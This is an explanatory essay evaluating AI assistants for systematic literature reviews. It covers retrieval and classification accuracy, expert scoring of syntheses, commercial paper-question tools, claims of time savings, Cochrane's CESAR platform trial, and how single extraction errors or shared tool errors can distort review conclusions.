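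A subscription doesn't remove every obstacle. Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. The journal *Weather*, which published 35 of the 102 articles, offers articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images. The login also both opened subscriptions and got the agents past websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate these effects.

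The five tools also missed older articles more often, finding 78% of those from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. If early studies of a treatment found larger effects than later ones, this bias would change the pooled result even if the assistant made no other mistake.

### Quoting an article and judging its importance

Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM then received all 102 articles and filled in a table with one row per article. One column recorded whether the article covered the plume substantially. For comparison, the last two columns below show what a program would score if it always gave the same answer.

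| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code | Always "substantial" | Always "passing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial articles right (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Passing mentions right (of 84) | 18 | 19 | 50 | 0 | 84 |
| Accuracy | 35% | 36% | 67% | 18% | 82% |

All three tools recognised every substantial article, but they also classified many passing mentions as substantial. Codex did this with 79% of the passing mentions, NotebookLM with 77% and Claude Code with 40%. Adjusted for chance, agreement with the reviewers was 0.09 for Codex and NotebookLM and 0.34 for Claude Code, where 1 is perfect. Since nearly all the errors were of this kind, a clearer definition of "substantial" might have prevented many of them, but the team tried only one prompt.

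The same tools were very good at copying text. Codex supplied 100 quotations, all word for word and on the page it named. Claude Code supplied 101, all word for word, but gave three wrong page numbers. NotebookLM altered the wording of seven out of 101. This is fairly good evidence that an assistant can extract a sentence perfectly and still misjudge its role in the article, because both tasks used the same papers and tools, although the reference classification was one team's judgement.

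### Two experts and three syntheses

The same three tools each wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts scored every theme from 1 to 5 on writing, depth, accuracy, insight and usefulness, without knowing which tool had written what. Reviewer A had led the published review, while Reviewer B, who studies severe storms, had no part in it.

| Average score | NotebookLM | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
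| Reviewer A | 3.68 | 3.34 | 4.32 |
| Reviewer B | 2.78 | 2.92 | 2.82 |

The experts gave the same score 24% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected if one of them had picked scores at random. They disagreed partly because Reviewer A scored almost a full point higher on average. With only two experts who disagreed this much, the ranking is very weak evidence of which tools are better.

The reviewers did agree that every tool's syntheses were more accurate than insightful. Reviewer B called the output "just a summary without any insights". The prompt probably contributed to this, because it required a source and page for every claim and included no request for interpretation.

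Checking the citations would not reveal some of the errors. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tools had instructions in the prompt not to claim consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus".

Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but also 61 of the 84 passing mentions. Codex cited 27 articles, 13 of them substantial. A reader could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether missing a paper or getting a long list is the greater problem for them.

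For the last theme, the tools proposed future research. Codex and Claude Code came close to all the main recommendations in the published review, such as tracing where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM mostly repeated gaps that the articles had already named. All three also proposed research on topics broader than the plume. The close matches are hard to interpret because four of the ten themes in the prompt reflected concerns from the published review, and that review may have been in the models' training data.

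No tool was best at every stage. Codex found the most articles, Claude Code was best at separating substantial articles from passing mentions, and the experts ranked the syntheses differently. Because each tool did each task once, on one topic, chance could explain many of the differences, though it is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 articles to 79. A single review can reveal how things go wrong, such as a website blocking a tool's requests, but not how often they go wrong in other fields.

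### Tools sold to researchers

Many researchers use commercial products built on a model rather than the model itself. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, evaluated five products that answer questions about uploaded papers. The tests took place between June and August 2025, and all five products used GPT-4, now an old model. A rater scored the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers prepared in advance, first for a single psychology paper and then for four papers together.

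| | Humata | AskYourPDF | ScienceOS | PDF.ai | ChatPDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a paper | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Addresses the point of the question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Reports that an answer is missing (one paper) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Compares several papers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Highlights the right passage | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Highlights are meant to let a reader check an answer quickly, but no product scored above 3 for them. Dathe and colleagues report that the highlights often didn't match the answers, but they give ratings rather than a count, so the failure rate is unknown. Some products highlighted whole pages or the reference list, and PDF.ai sometimes highlighted passages when it had given no answer. The researcher then has to search the paper for the evidence, which may take longer than skimming it in the first place.

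Since all five products used GPT-4, the differences between them must come mainly from the surrounding software or from the raters. Two people divided up the products, so only one person rated each. Differences between the raters could easily explain a 2 versus a 3, but probably not a 1 versus a 5 for reporting that an answer is missing. A model's test score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a product using that model performs.

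Even an accurate highlight may not support the answer. *ReviewPilot* labels an extracted value "verified" if its software finds the quoted excerpt in the paper, and its developers acknowledge that this shows only that the words are there. Suppose an assistant reports that Trial B randomised 256 people and quotes the sentence "256 participants took the final test". The software would label the value "verified" because the sentence is in the paper, even though 256 is the number who took the final test, not the number randomised.

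Between November 2025 and January 2026, Dathe and colleagues also tested five tools that search for literature. One rater counted a source as usable if it existed, was scientific and peer-reviewed, and fitted the question. Perplexity listed 71 sources, of which 15 were usable. You.com listed 82, but only 23 were distinct, and 19 of those were usable. DeepSeek provided no sources. Identical searches returned lists that overlapped by at most 28%. The prompt contained only a research question and didn't ask for papers, so a more detailed request might have produced better lists.

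### From weeks to hours

Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026) reported on 3 December that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster, according to a paper from Oxford and Imperial College London. The figure and the universities match those of *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, which tests a system called AgentSLR on reviews of dangerous infectious diseases. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the system took 20 hours per disease, while human work would take an estimated 385 hours, about 19 times as long.

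Another abstract from the project, *AgentSLR* (2026), reports a reduction in time by a factor of 58, from about seven weeks to 20 hours. The factor is larger because it compares days instead of hours. At eight hours a day, 385 hours of work takes 48 days, while a computer running continuously for 20 hours takes 0.83 of a day. The seven-week figure also assumes that people work seven days a week. At five days a week, the work would take nearly ten weeks.

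Neither factor includes the time people need to check the output. On average, 395 papers per disease reached the extraction stage. If a person spent ten minutes checking each one, that would add 66 hours, for a total of 86. The review would still be about 4.5 times faster than the human estimate.

The output needs checking. None of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, had an average F1 above 0.67 for the contents of extracted records. The team didn't evaluate the final written reports or any meta-analysis, so the quality of a report produced in 20 hours is unknown. The *AgentSLR* abstract describes performance as comparable to that of human researchers, but the longer paper concludes that the models aren't reliable enough to work unsupervised in this field.

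Newer models may do better. In a test of models that included gpt-6-luna, *ReviewPilot* reached an extraction F1 of 0.788 on part of the same expert data. But the test covered only five fields, all describing disease-transmission models. The developers had also refined the system using its scores on the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new review.

Other claims about time have similar problems. *Validation of an Agentic Large Language Model (LLM) System* (2026), a conference abstract from a system's developers, compares 34 hours of computing with an estimated 763 hours for trained researchers. Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making*, a page advertising its research tool, cites user reports of time savings of "up to 80%". According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects studies of such tools, writing prompts and checking results can offset the savings. It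 would be better to time two teams doing the same review, one with AI and one without, and include the time spent on every correction.

### People and AI on the same review

How much AI helps depends on who does which step. In the AgentSLR study, the system kept 81% of the relevant papers when it screened both abstracts and full texts, and 92% when people screened the abstracts and it screened only the full texts. But the researchers counted a paper as relevant if those same people had included it in the end, so the human abstract screening couldn't lose any relevant papers. The 92% therefore measures only how well the system screened full texts, and leaves out the papers a different human team would have lost when screening abstracts.

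AI can also replace one of the two people in double extraction, which is a cautious use because a person still reads every paper. Dathe and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which Elicit and ChatGPT, acting as second reviewers, extracted about 90% of the required data correctly. The tools did best on basic characteristics of the studies and participants.

Avis et al. (2026) tried three kinds of AI tool while producing 19 rapid evidence summaries for a programme of the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. They found the tools promising mainly in the early stages of research. Dathe and colleagues similarly consider such tools useful for a quick overview but risky for precise facts.

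A more accurate assistant doesn't always produce a more accurate review. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which people and a better AI performed no better together when an update made the AI behave in ways its users didn't expect. People may also check a tool's work less carefully when they trust it more. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of facts wrong and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, which leaves 2% of facts wrong. A better assistant gets only 4% wrong, but reviewers trust it more and catch 25% of its errors, which leaves 3% wrong. If an experiment scored only the assistants, the second would rank higher even though it leaves more errors in the review.

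### Cochrane's platform trial

A growing number of studies test whether AI can reproduce parts of a Cochrane review much faster than usual. According to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, Cochrane considers many existing evaluations methodologically limited and notes that they often rely on studies by the tools' developers. Cochrane has therefore started an independent evaluation, CESAR. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) provide the protocol in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*.

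Cochrane intends to test AI tools in roughly 15 review updates while author teams are working on them. Slides hosted by the National Academies describe a comparison of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on individual review tasks. This would provide the direct comparison that the estimates of time saved lack.

Cochrane ranked 18 eligible proposals from tool developers and passed the nine highest-scoring ones to an advisory group. It gave double weight to two criteria, how well a tool followed recommendations on responsible AI use and how well its developers had evaluated it. These criteria make sense for Cochrane, but they mean that good results wouldn't automatically apply to less carefully tested tools.

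The design comes from medicine, where an adaptive platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group. Researchers can drop treatments that don't work and add new ones without starting again. With 100 tasks per group, a trial of three tools would need 600 tasks if each tool had its own control group, but 400 if they shared one.

This flexibility suits AI better than a conventional trial does, since a company may replace a model before researchers publish a result about it. But if a company updates a model halfway through, the results before and after may apply to two different tools. If a new tool joins late, researchers should compare it with people working on the same reviews, because earlier reviews may have been easier.

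The number of reviews also limits what CESAR can conclude. As with test questions about the same paper, 100 facts from each of 15 reviews provide less information than 1,500 independent facts. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of facts per review and $\rho$ is the correlation between facts from the same review. With $\rho$ at 0.05, which is fairly low, the divisor is 5.95 and the 1,500 facts are worth about 250. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the margin of error rises from 1.5 points to 3.7. It would be wider still for a tool tested in only some of the reviews.

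CESAR doesn't appear to have published results yet. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe its aim as providing a continuously updated answer instead of a single verdict.

### Do test scores predict performance in real reviews?

There is little direct evidence on this. AgentSLR comes closest, because it scored gpt-oss-120b against an existing expert dataset and had six epidemiologists judge a sample of the model's output. The system looked for data on outbreaks, mathematical models of transmission, and parameters such as how many people each patient infects.

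| | Parameters | Transmission models | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the data: F1 on the test | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Detections that the epidemiologists judged relevant | 66% | 40% | 61% |
| Contents of records: F1 on the test | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Contents that the epidemiologists judged accurate | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Competence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The system scored highest at detecting transmission models, but the epidemiologists found it least useful there. Its F1 of 0.91 would mean that at least 83% of its detections were right, while the epidemiologists accepted only 40%. The two figures may count different things, such as whole papers in the test and separate records in the expert survey. If so, the test measured something less relevant to a working epidemiologist. The test scores were also poor predictors of which records would have the most accurate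 contents, though the experts' accuracy ratings were too close together to support a firm conclusion.

Three kinds of data from one system can't establish whether test results generally predict how well tools perform in real reviews. The obvious study would give several tools a graded test, use them in real reviews and correlate the two sets of results. But to be statistically significant, the correlation would have to be at least 0.88 with five tools, or 0.67 with nine.

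It would be easier to compare predicted and actual errors for each kind of task. Suppose a tool scores 99% for sample sizes and 70% for risk of bias on a graded test, and then processes 20 trials in each of 15 reviews. At those rates, it would make three errors in the 300 sample sizes and 90 in the 300 risk-of-bias judgements. If the reviewers find 20 and 95, the test predicted the judgement errors well but badly underestimated the extraction errors. The researchers would need to choose one version of the tool and record its predicted scores before the reviews began, and people who hadn't seen the tool's answers should prepare the correct ones.

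Such a study should also measure the errors that remain after people check the output, because those are the errors that reach readers. CESAR could collect much of this information if its tools were also given a graded test.

Subject matter may make performance harder to predict. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for policy research, because general tests don't fully capture that work. Systems sorted claims about reports into six categories of truthfulness and were right 48% to 54% of the time. The test doesn't cover synthesis, because the team left claims that span several reports for future work.

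Even with a score that predicted errors perfectly, a reviewer wouldn't know how many errors are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, lists this as an open question. Leading organisations now permit AI in reviews, but Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist quoted in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, calls their guidance "very general".

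### A wrong number and a wrong conclusion

The acceptable error rate should depend on how much harm an error could do, since one serious error could easily do more harm than a hundred minor ones. If an assistant records 256 people in Trial B instead of 260, the table is wrong but the pooled result doesn't change. If it concludes that the exercise programme works and leaves out the problem with Trial C, a guideline panel might recommend the programme to thousands of patients.

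However, a wrong number can also cause a wrong conclusion. Suppose the assistant misplaces a decimal point and records Trial B's standard error as 0.05 instead of 0.5. Trial B's weight rises from 4 to 400, and the pooled benefit of all three trials becomes 0.51 points, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.60. The result now looks very precise and stays statistically significant even without Trial C, so this one extraction error hides the fact that the conclusion depends on a flawed trial.

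Reviewers should therefore decide what to check by how much the conclusion depends on it, as well as by the level of the task. They could repeat the analysis with each number changed to a plausible wrong value, then spend most of their time checking the numbers that change the result. For the three trials, they would start with the standard errors and the dropouts in Trial C, and could leave the number randomised in Trial B until later.

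When an assistant excludes a relevant paper, the mistake is harder to catch than when it includes an irrelevant one, which someone will probably notice when reading it. Nobody may look at the excluded paper again. A team could reduce this risk by having a person screen a random sample of the rejected papers.

AI errors may also affect many reviews at once. Abogunrin, in *The Evidence Synthesis Landscape*, warns that they may be systematic and harder to detect than random ones. Suppose 20 reviews each have a 5% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, on average one review will be wrong, and the others may help expose it. If all the teams use the same assistant and its mistakes always occur together, there is a 5% chance that all 20 reviews are wrong and a 95% chance that none is. If all 20 are wrong, they will agree with each other, and a guideline panel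 will have no correct review among them to expose the error.
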